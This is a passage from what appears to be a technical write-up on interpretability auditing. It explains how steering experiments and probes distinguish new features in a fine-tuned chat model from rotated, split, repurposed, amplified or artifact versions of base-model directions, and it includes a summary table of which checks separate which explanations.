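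To test steering on the base model, the auditor puts a few sample dialogues in the prompt so that the model answers questions. Across 12 strengths, adding the latent's vector raises needless corrections from 2% to at most 4%, and adding a random vector raises them to 3%. The direction computed from the base model has no larger effect on that model, but adding it to the chat model raises needless corrections from 3% to 41%.

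Chat training repurposed the feature. An existing direction for false claims is now active on users' questions, and it causes the chat model's later layers to produce a correction. An auditor who relied on the chat-only label and the failed steering in the base model would have called the feature new.

The verdict depends on how the auditor describes the property. If the description were "this user has made a false assumption", the probe would have to work on the base model's activations for users' questions, and if it failed there, this narrower feature could count as new.

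### Which explanations the checks can separate

Some explanations predict the same measurements. In the earlier example of requests about weapons and insults, fine-tuning widened a small difference already present in the base model's activations. An auditor can describe this as splitting a feature for harmful requests or as amplifying a weak feature that distinguishes the two kinds. Both descriptions fit the same activations, so an auditor can't choose between them by measuring those activations.

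The table leaves out the placebo and behaviour checks because they test whether a candidate matters for the trained behaviour and are less useful for identifying which kind of change produced it. The last column marks the pairs that no current check separates and lists the conditions under which this happens.

| Explanation | Base activations | Other seeds and widths | After alignment | Added to the base model | No check separates it from |
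|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | Readable along a different direction | Reappears | Matches an old direction if the whole space turned | Works best with the base model's version | New, if the new feature always accompanies an old one in fixed proportion |
| Split | The parts are readable, perhaps faintly | Parts may merge in a narrower dictionary | Parts remain distinct | May produce the broader behaviour | Amplified, if a faint difference between the parts grew |
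| Repurposed | Readable along the same direction, perhaps on other text | Reappears | Matches an old direction | May fail if the later circuit is missing | New, if the base model uses the direction only on text nobody tested |
| Amplified | Same direction, but weaker on the same text | Reappears | Same direction, still stronger after an orthogonal alignment | Often works at the higher strength | Split, as above; new, if the base signal is too faint to detect |
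| Dictionary artifact | Usually as readable as in the fine-tuned model | Often disappears or changes | No consistent result | Similar effect in both models | New, if the feature is so rare that few runs learn it |
| New | Not readable on any text tested | Reappears if common enough | No match | May work or fail | Rotated, repurposed, amplified or artifact, under the conditions above |
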